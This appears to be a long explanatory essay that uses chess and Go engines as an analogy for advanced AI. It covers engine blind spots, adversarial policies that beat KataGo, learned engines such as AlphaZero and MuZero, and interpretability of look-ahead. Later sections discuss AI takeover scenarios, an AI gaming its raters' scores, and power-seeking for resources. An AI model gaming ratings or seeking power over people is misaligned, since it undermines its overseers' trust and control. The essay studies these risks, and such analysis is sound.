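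Chess is mostly like the second case, since a player who is a rook up is usually still winning after most sensible moves. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues studied when looking ahead helps in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found that pathology is worst when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation can give only a few different scores. They also found that it wasn't widespread in real games, though parts of chess could show it. In *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008), Luštrek made the values of nearby positions depend on one another in a way modelled on chess, and the pathology disappeared.

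Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, points to another reason. He ran a program with two evaluation functions, one that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree and one that recognised them at various levels. Deeper search made play worse only with the first. In chess, checkmates can occur at almost any depth, so a search keeps finding positions whose outcome is certain.

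In a fortress, the rules don't decide the result until the fifty-move draw. The evaluation's errors also aren't independent, because it makes the same mistake in every position. If every position within reach scores +9, minimax returns +9 however deep the search goes. The similarity between neighbouring positions normally protects chess engines from pathology, but it doesn't help when all their scores are wrong in the same way. Deeper search corrects a proxy when it reaches positions that the proxy scores correctly, or positions where the rules decide the result.

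### Plaskett's Puzzle

An engine can also undervalue a winning position. Gijs van Breukelen composed a chess problem in 1970 in which White is behind on material but can force checkmate, partly by giving up a knight. The problem became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

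*Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) tests the puzzle on Leela and Stockfish 14, which already had a neural evaluation. The original puzzle has a flaw that lets Black escape mate, though White still wins. Stockfish scored the original at −2.84 for White after 77 seconds, at a depth of 30 half-moves, and the winning move wasn't among its five best. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, the score was +3.99. In a corrected version, where White has a forced mate in 15 moves, Stockfish found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes.

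Leela examined 60 million positions in the corrected version and didn't find the mate. Maharaj and colleagues calculated that this gave Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, based on the two programs' speeds in a leading engine tournament. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on one wrong move and only 7.4% on the right one, because its network had rated the wrong move as more promising. When the researchers played the right first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same position.

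The proxy affected which moves the engines searched as well as how they scored positions. Stockfish searches less deeply after moves that seem poor, and the knight sacrifice seems poor because it loses material. But it does eventually search those moves more deeply, and once the search reaches checkmate, the rules override the evaluation. One puzzle can't settle which design is better, and the fortress game above had the opposite result. In both cases, the program that got it wrong was far stronger than any human.

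### Attacks on KataGo

Neither the fortress nor the puzzle gives a human a practical way to beat Stockfish. In Go, however, people found a practical way to beat KataGo, which was also far beyond human level and was the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of them by surrounding them. KataGo searches ahead but learned by self-play, so it isn't a classical engine in the narrow sense.

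Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. It played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

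Another attacker, trained against the repaired version, lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo already plays well above human level. Against the unrepaired program, it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

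The attacker played Go badly and lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because ratings put all players in a single order. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

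KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The existing attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the new version, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo had continued to train on ring positions, but a new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, getting it to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

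The researchers next ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo trained against each other in turn. This made attacks harder but did not stop them. With some search, the final KataGo almost always beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

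Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of neural network, in case the original design was too focused on small areas of the board. An attacker still won 78% of games against the new program, which suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. They suspect self-play. Such rings may rarely arise when a program always plays a copy of itself, so it gets little practice with them, but an opponent who aims for them can produce them in almost every game.

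### Winning despite the gaps

Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't automatically make a system robust, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve outside Go, where tasks are less well defined. The essay on Stockfish draws a different lesson, that a system can be very powerful despite such weaknesses. It puts Stockfish's rating at 3700, against a human record of 2882. Taken at face value, that gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.99 against a player with the record rating, even though beginners can see that some of its evaluations are wrong. By analogy, the author expects that an AI could take control of the world while still failing at some things people find easy. The author's example is an AI that beats people at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

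Both lessons are right about the games they come from. The cases differ in whether an opponent can steer the game towards the weakness, and in what happens then. A fortress is rare, and the player who reaches one only draws. Opponents can easily bring about KataGo's rings, and KataGo then loses the game. The essay is therefore right that a list of an AI's failures doesn't prove it is safe, but whether the AI would win anyway depends on what the failures are. People hoping to exploit a failure would also need to find it. The Go researchers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but nobody can count on that in a real conflict with an AI.

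Chess also has a final result, which most tasks people want AI to do lack. When Stockfish scores a fortress at +7 and the game ends in a draw, the result exposes the error, and Fishtest can measure how much such errors affect the engine's results. Suppose an AI writes policy advice and its developers score the advice by how much readers like it. If readers like bad advice, the score will be high and no final result will expose the error. Some tasks do reveal errors, as when a program crashes or a forecast turns out wrong, but the evidence may come late or cover only part of what mattered.

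A reliable final score is not enough either, because game results expose only the errors that occur in games people have played. After KataGo's release in 2019, many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

Contradictions can reveal some of an engine's errors even when there is no known result to check against. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares an engine's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If castling is no longer possible, for example, a position and its mirror image are equally good. When the two scores differ, at least one must be wrong, and Leela failed some of these checks. The same method could test an AI's advice by asking the same question in different ways. It would not catch the fortress error, though, because the mirror image of a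 fortress is also a fortress, and an engine that scores both at +7 is consistent.

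## AlphaZero, MuZero and engines that learn what was once written by hand

Leela, the program that saved a draw against Stockfish with a fortress, follows the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Researchers have since built programs that also learn the rules, and programs that play well without an explicit search, so every part of a classical engine now has a learned substitute. A common objection to using chess engines as an analogy for advanced AI is that programmers wrote the engines by hand, whereas developers train modern AI systems. Learned engines let us examine how much that difference matters.

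### Learning the evaluation

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, as a first guess about where to look. It also returns an estimate of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

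AlphaZero also replaced alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the program hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in a running average for each move that led there.

At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

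Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average score so far on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a later program that reused AlphaZero's constants.

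Suppose the program has made 100 tries in a position. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average score of 0.55 and a probability of 0.6. It has tried another only 3 times, with an average score of 0.50 and a probability of 0.1. The formula gives 0.64 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second move. After 30 tries, the second move's bonus would be only about 0.05, and it would need a good average score to get many more tries. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

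The tree search averages over the opponent's replies, but it mostly avoids overrating a move because it chooses those replies from the opponent's point of view. In the small example used earlier to explain minimax, move A had replies worth +3 and −2 to the engine. Weighting them equally gives +0.5, although any sensible opponent would choose the −2. If nine in ten simulations go to the −2 reply, A's average is −1.5, and it gets closer to the minimax value of −2 as the search continues.

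Silver and colleagues thought averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest error up the tree. This is consistent with minimax pathology. Averaging doesn't help when the errors all go the same way, as in a fortress. A search guided by a network's guesses can also overlook the only winning move, as Leela's did in Plaskett's Puzzle.

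Training starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense. AlphaZero plays both sides, using 800 simulations per move, and the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's estimate v with the actual result. If the network gave a position +0.4, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96 after a loss and (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 after a draw. The second term compares the network's move probabilities p with π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The third discourages large settings (its c is a different constant from the one in the search). The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so as the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from a better guess.

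AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to adjust the network. In test games at one second per move, it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It learned from no human games, and almost the same program, trained separately, mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found hand-written guidelines that worked well for judging Go positions, so in Go the program learned to do something that people had not been able to write good rules for.

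### The dispute over the match

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the result meant little by itself. In comments that Pineta reposted on the Lichess forum (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*), he objected to the fixed minute per move, which made Stockfish's code for recognising critical positions and using more time on them useless. In most competitions, as one critic told The Register (*Checkmate*, 2017), each player gets a fixed amount of time for the whole game and decides how to divide it. Romstad added that the version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. chess24 also mentions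 complaints that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already searched.

The full paper, published in *Science* in 2018, answered most of this. chess24 reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a new 1,000-game match, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, with 32 times as much memory as before and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had a book of prepared openings. The paper's captions, reproduced by the blog Chess for All Ages (2019), list further tests against a newer Stockfish and from set opening positions.

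AlphaZero scored 0.5745 in the longer match, with 839 draws. That corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the gap in the first match. The critics were right that the conditions mattered, but Stockfish still lost under fairer ones. The two programs also ran on different kinds of chip, and there is no agreed way to equalise those. The exact margin matters little for the analogy, because AlphaZero had no hand-written rules for judging pawn structure or king safety and still played at least as well as the best program that did.

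AlphaZero's code still contained the rules of the game. It used them to work out the position after each move in the search, to set the probability of illegal moves to zero, and to recognise and score finished games.

### Learning the rules

MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, has no code for the rules inside its search. It has a learned model in three parts:

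s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the program's observations, which in chess are the last 100 board positions, into a block of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward r. The function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

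To search a line with a knight move, a pawn capture in reply and then a rook check, MuZero applies h once to the current position and g once for each of the three moves. It applies f to each new state to select where to search next. The tree search works much as in AlphaZero, but it moves between hidden states rather than chess positions.

The researchers trained MuZero on stretches of self-play games, applying g five times in a row with the moves MuZero had played. They adjusted all three functions together so that the predictions at each step matched the search's preferred moves and the game's final result. In games that award points along the way, they also trained the model to predict those points. The training never compared hidden states with the real board, so a hidden state could in principle leave out a pawn that made no difference to the result.

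MuZero changes one of the contrasts drawn earlier between chess and Soares's diamond problem, in which a program has to find carbon atoms in a model it has built itself. MuZero also builds its own model, and its programmers don't specify which numbers in it, if any, represent the king. It can learn to play without this information because the result of each practice game comes from outside the model, as the reward does in AIXI. Soares's problem remains for goals that no outside source can score correctly.

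In chess, MuZero matched AlphaZero when both used 800 simulations per move. In Go, it used a smaller network and played slightly better. The researchers also let it search for up to ten seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as in training. It still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, so errors in the learned model did not build up enough to hurt its play.

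The researchers also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where its only inputs were the screen and its own past actions. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for the best earlier program, and it beat that program in 42 of the games. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives no points until the player completes a long series of correct actions, MuZero scored zero, while the human scored 4,753. In *Solaris* it scored 57, well below the 1,236 that random play achieved. Longer searches also helped less than in Go, and scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. The researchers thought this might be because MuZero's model of the Atari games was less accurate.

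### What MuZero still received

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero works without knowledge of the rules, which is true within its search. But before each real move, the environment gives it a list of the legal moves and it discards all the others. Deeper in the search it has no list, but it learns to give almost no probability to illegal moves because they never occur in its training games. It also cannot recognise checkmate in the search tree and can search past the end of the game, so the researchers trained it to treat a finished game as a state that never changes.

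In training, every chess game gave MuZero the true result, whether a win, draw or loss, and every Atari game gave it the true score. People also designed the format in which MuZero received positions and moves, including the eight grids that encode a chess move.

Most important, MuZero trained in a perfect simulator. For chess, code applied the rules exactly, and the researchers used 1,000 chips to play the training games. For Atari, they trained it on 20 billion frames of each game, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed.

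Having the rules and having a perfect simulator are different advantages. A program with the rules can work out what would follow from a move before playing it, even in positions it has never reached, whereas a program that can only practise in a simulator has to play moves to find out what they do, then generalise to positions it hasn't tried. This difference turned out to matter little in chess, because a program can practise enough to make the same kinds of mistake thousands of times. It matters a lot for a company deciding whether to merge with a competitor, because the company can't try the merger a million times and learn from the failures.

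Schrittwieser and colleagues hope that their method will extend to "real-world domains for which there exists no perfect simulator". That is plausible, but all their experiments used a perfect simulator, since an Atari emulator applies a game's rules as exactly as a chess program does. A version of MuZero that reused its old games provides better evidence. It learned from 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and still reached a median score of 731%, so a learned model can manage with far less practice. This version still needed correct scores and the chance to start again after every failure. The researchers also excluded games with hidden information, such as poker, from the method's scope, and made the model predict a single outcome for each action, although actions in the world often have uncertain effects.

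MuZero also lacks the classical engine's guarantee against overlooking a mate in two moves. If its model gives a legal reply almost no probability, the search may never examine that reply, and the program can choose a move that the reply refutes. An AI that plans with a learned model of the world can likewise miss an outcome to which its model gives almost no probability.

### Playing without a search

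Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) asked how well a network could play without searching during the game. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games between people, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken about 24 years on a single processor.

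They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the score Stockfish would give a move in a given position. The largest had 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To play, the program predicts a score for each legal move and picks the move with the highest score. It never generates the opponent's reply or any later position.

Playing blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Memory can't explain this, since fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The researchers also ran a tournament between several programs, with and without search:

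| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network, no search | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's value network, no search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
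| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

Search adds 478 Elo points to the rating of AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so its expected score against that version is about 0.09 per game.

The transformer's rating of 2895 came from games against people. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. And the transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

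Its other weaknesses come from using only the current position as input. Without a record of the game, it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also be slow to finish a game it is winning. In one game, a smaller version of the program could have forced mate in three moves but started a mate in five instead, because both options had the highest possible predicted score. Since it keeps no record of its earlier choices, it may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.

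The researchers partly fixed the first problem by having the program check whether its next move would repeat the position again. For the second, they used Stockfish when the network's top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's top move. The games on Lichess therefore included a little search, in positions that were already won.

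Producing the training data also took a lot of search, since Stockfish looked ahead to calculate each of the 15.3 billion scores. The network learned to approximate the results of that search without searching during play. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way probably can't become much stronger than Stockfish. AlphaZero doesn't have this limit, because its own search keeps producing better moves for the network to imitate.

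### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search could be relying on patterns in the current position, such as the shape of a knight fork (an attack by a knight on two pieces at once), or it could be working out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's policy network, the part that suggests moves, works out future moves. They turned off the tree search, without which the network still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

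Each of the 15 layers in Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to study what information the network holds about a particular square. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

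Researchers used a technique called activation patching. They changed one detail of a puzzle, such as the position of a single piece, so that Leela chose a different move but the weaker network's output barely changed. They ran Leela on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the changed version. If Leela then gave the right move a much lower probability, the original activations must have carried information necessary for choosing it.

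In the tenth layer, the square where the third half-move would land was unusually important. In the example, this is h4, which no rook has reached yet. Replacing its activations lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also recorded the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

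They also found an attention head, a component of the network, that often carries information from the third half-move's square to the first one's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

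Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small program for reading information from activations. Given the network's activations for the starting position and the destination of the first move, the probe predicted the third half-move with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings reached only 15%, so the first probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

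The patching is stronger evidence than the probe, because information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Together they are good evidence that Leela's network uses future moves in at least some positions. They are not evidence of minimax, because the researchers looked at one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose hard puzzles that Leela had solved, which made them more likely to find look-ahead. And this version of Leela learned from games in which an earlier version had used tree search, so, like the transformer, it had search results to imitate.

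### Planning with a language model

In December 2024, DeepMind researchers brought search back and used a network to do all the work that the rules used to do. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text describing positions and moves in chess and three other board games. It learned to write out the position after a move, the legal moves with their values, and the result if the game was over. It is built like a language model but, unlike the general language models discussed later, it learned only from records of games.

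In external search, an ordinary program ran a Monte Carlo tree search using the model's text at every step, with no chess program to check it. The method reached grandmaster level while considering only around 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. The search abandoned a branch if the model wrote something in the wrong format, but it would not catch a wrong position in the right format, so it relied on the model rarely making such mistakes.

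In internal search, the model wrote out a search tree as text before choosing a move. Schultz and colleagues trained it to do this on minimax trees up to three levels deep, with values from Stockfish. In one example, the model first ranked the wrong move highest, but after writing out a small tree it chose the only winning move. It played better when it could write larger trees.

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers does something similar, and this is probably the closest resemblance between a classical engine and current AI systems. Schultz and colleagues could build their training trees from correct positions, legal moves and Stockfish's scores, but someone training a model to plan a negotiation in the same way has no comparable source to copy from.

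### Later studies of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues left open whether Leela's network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. He also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move, though the probe's accuracy was low at that depth.

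The look-ahead was patchy. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square. In two groups of puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, no single head had a strong effect.

When the opponent's reply went to a different square from the other moves, patching that square never had much effect either, although probes could recover some information about the reply square. This is odd if the network is doing anything like minimax, in which the opponent's best reply determines the value of a move. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same thing and suggested that the replies in their puzzles might be too obvious to matter.

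A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors (tendencies picked up from training) override look-ahead in Leela's network, and that transformers like the one trained on Stockfish's scores may have the same conflict. If so, finding a planning mechanism in an AI system would not be enough to predict that the system will follow its plan.

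*Chessformer* (2026) finds parts of a chess network that respond to forks and pins on particular squares, which is closer to recognising patterns than to looking ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines an eight-layer network that can play at different Elo settings. For knight forks, the parts that most influence its choice lie in deeper layers at higher settings. Deeper layers come later in the network's calculation, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the network is considering later moves.

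According to the same paper, researchers study these questions in chess because they can list the legal moves in any position and check a network's answer with a strong engine. Neither is possible for language, so even if language models plan internally in a similar way, that will be harder to show.

### What learned engines change in the analogy

Engines can play chess well without a hand-written evaluation, coded rules or an explicit search tree. AlphaZero's evaluation is an opaque network, so it is a weak objection to an argument from chess that modern AI systems are opaque networks nobody programmed move by move. A critic has to show that the argument depends on one of the parts that learning replaced, as some do, including the one about never overlooking a mate in two.

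When people call a system a black box, they tend to confuse how it makes judgments with what it was trained to do, but learned engines show the difference. Nobody can read AlphaZero's criteria for a good position, but its makers know exactly what its training rewarded, because they set the reward at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A language model's criteria are just as hard to read, and its training rewards are only proxies for what people want.

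All the programs in this section had accurate feedback during training, either from true results or from an engine far stronger than any human. Their goal stayed the same throughout training and competition. They also worked in a closed world, where they competed at the same game they had practised. Replacing formulas with networks changed none of these conditions. Even a closed world didn't guarantee enough practice, since KataGo played millions of games without learning to deal with rings of stones.

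These features matter most for arguments about how quickly AI could improve. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish in four hours because it could play millions of practice games that required only computing time, each with a correct result within minutes. Its speed is weak evidence that an AI could overtake human experts in medicine just as suddenly, because a drug trial can take years, costs a great deal and may still give the wrong answer. The inference is much stronger for formal mathematics, where a program can check a finished proof in seconds and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

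## Deep Blue and predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue to argue that people can predict what a more capable machine will achieve without knowing how. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. None of its programmers could play as well as Kasparov, so by building a program that could beat him, they gave up the ability to predict its moves. They still knew that its moves would be aimed at winning, because they had written the procedure that chose them.

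Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes the first half of this. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about a mind greater than ours and was told by his editor that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names the resulting state of mind. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

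The principle applies to whole games rather than every move, since even a beginner can guess that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. It fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. It also applies only to people working without a machine's help. A reader of Arbital objected that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But Kasparov puts the machine's speed at 200 million moves per second, so someone who checked one move per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work.

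However, a weaker player can sometimes predict a stronger one's moves with a machine's help. The attackers that beat KataGo were much weaker players, but they could use a copy of its network to predict its replies. People who have a copy of an advanced AI may likewise be able to predict some of its actions by running the copy, even if the AI is far more capable than they are.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky examines his belief that Kasparov plays better chess than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. His own chess is too weak to tell them apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position, but he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win. He compares this to riding through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, wherever in the city they start.

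A reader's comment on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* points out that coin tosses are also unpredictable individually but predictable in total. In 10,000 tosses, the share of heads will almost always be between 48% and 52%. But if someone turns the first 1,000 coins to tails, the expected share of heads falls to 45%, because the other tosses don't compensate. A driver who finds a road closed compensates by taking another road, and still reaches the airport.

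### An opponent who moves at random

Arbital separates the two kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will play each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you would give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities. You are exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but you expect Deep Blue to do far better. So besides your move probabilities, your prediction of the result must depend on your belief that Deep Blue chooses moves for their consequences, even though you can't work out those consequences yourself.

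The two programs also differ in what you should conclude from a surprising move. Suppose the program can play an ordinary move that gives it a 50% chance of winning, or a strange queen sacrifice. You think there is a 95% chance that the sacrifice is a blunder, which would leave it with a 10% chance of winning, and a 5% chance that it is brilliant, which would give it 90%. Deep Blue can tell which it is, so you expect it to sacrifice the queen 5% of the time. RandomBlue will also do so 5% of the time, but without knowing. If a player of the same strength finishes the game in either case, the chances of winning after the sacrifice are:

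Deep Blue: 0.90
RandomBlue: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

Before the move, you would have given Deep Blue a 52% chance of winning and RandomBlue 48%. After seeing each make the same unlikely move, you would raise Deep Blue's chance to 90% and lower RandomBlue's to 14%.

This reasoning is only as good as your grounds for thinking that the machine judged the move better than you did. When Stockfish gives up a rook to delay a draw in a fortress, someone who has recognised the fortress has no reason to be impressed. Similarly, an AI agent that does something odd at work may have found a better method or made a mistake. Unless it has a record on similar tasks, observers don't know whether to raise or lower their expectations.

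### What the prediction needs

Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. If you faced a very strong program without knowing whether it was playing chess or losing chess, you couldn't predict from its strength who would end up with more pieces. People could be in the same position with an advanced AI, knowing that it is good at achieving its goal but not what the goal is, because its objective comes out of training and nobody can read it in the code.

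Arbital suggests that one way to make predictions in such a case is to look for a simple description of what the agent's past actions achieved and guess that this was its goal. But several goals can fit the same record. An AI that has always pleased the people who rate its answers may be trying to help them or trying to get high ratings, and these goals could lead to very different results once it has other ways to influence the ratings.

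We can also predict an agent's means without knowing its goal. If we found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could work out that it moved energy around efficiently, even if we had no idea what the energy was for. We may therefore be surer of an agent's intermediate steps than of its final goal. The prediction that a capable AI will try to obtain energy, money or computing power is of this kind. It is less certain than the prediction that Deep Blue would win, because the usefulness of a resource depends on the goal. Extra pieces help with almost any plan in ordinary chess but are a burden in losing chess, where the aim is to lose all your pieces.

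The prediction also needs a measured gap in skill. Deep Blue is a weaker example than it seems, because it lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, as a reader notes in a correction to Arbital's *Deep Blue*. It won the rematch in 1997, but nobody could have been confident of that result beforehand. We can confidently predict that Deep Blue would beat an ordinary player, and Elo ratings justify this because both sides have played many rated games.

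Even in chess, a single number simplifies the difference between two players. In a story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025), a character called Tessa tells a chess player that the rating gap reflects many small differences in skill. These are "not perfectly aligned", but they mostly favour the higher-rated player, and each matters according to how often that kind of position arises. An opponent who picks the positions can therefore beat a much stronger player, as attackers did against the Go program KataGo.

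No comparable rating exists for AI systems in general. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability lack a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, the way each extra degree means the same increase in temperature. If he is right, tests may show that one system is better than another but not by how much.

A chess game can also end only in a win, a draw or a loss, and everyone agrees in advance what each one is. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An AI that acts in the world need not be limited in this way. If a company tells one to increase profits, the managers may be right to predict that profits will rise, but that prediction covers an enormous range of outcomes, including some that they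 would have wanted to prevent.

Finally, skill has to decide the contest. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so a large enough advantage almost always shows in a single game. A reader commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* doubts that this carries over to the wider world, where an intelligence advantage may matter only on average over a long time. The reader gives the example of a meteorologist, who can't predict the weather a year ahead much better than anyone else. If the side with better judgement wins 55% of contests, it will win the majority in about 84% of series of 101 contests. But a single contest is almost a toss-up, and a struggle for control of the world might happen only once.

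### Long plans in a chaotic world

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman developed this doubt into a detailed objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, and that somebody may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They deny that this is enough for people to lose control. Such an AI would face people with their own AIs for writing code, designing proteins or securing computers. To win, it would have to be more powerful than those people and their tools combined. They therefore think that a loss of control requires a second assumption, that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

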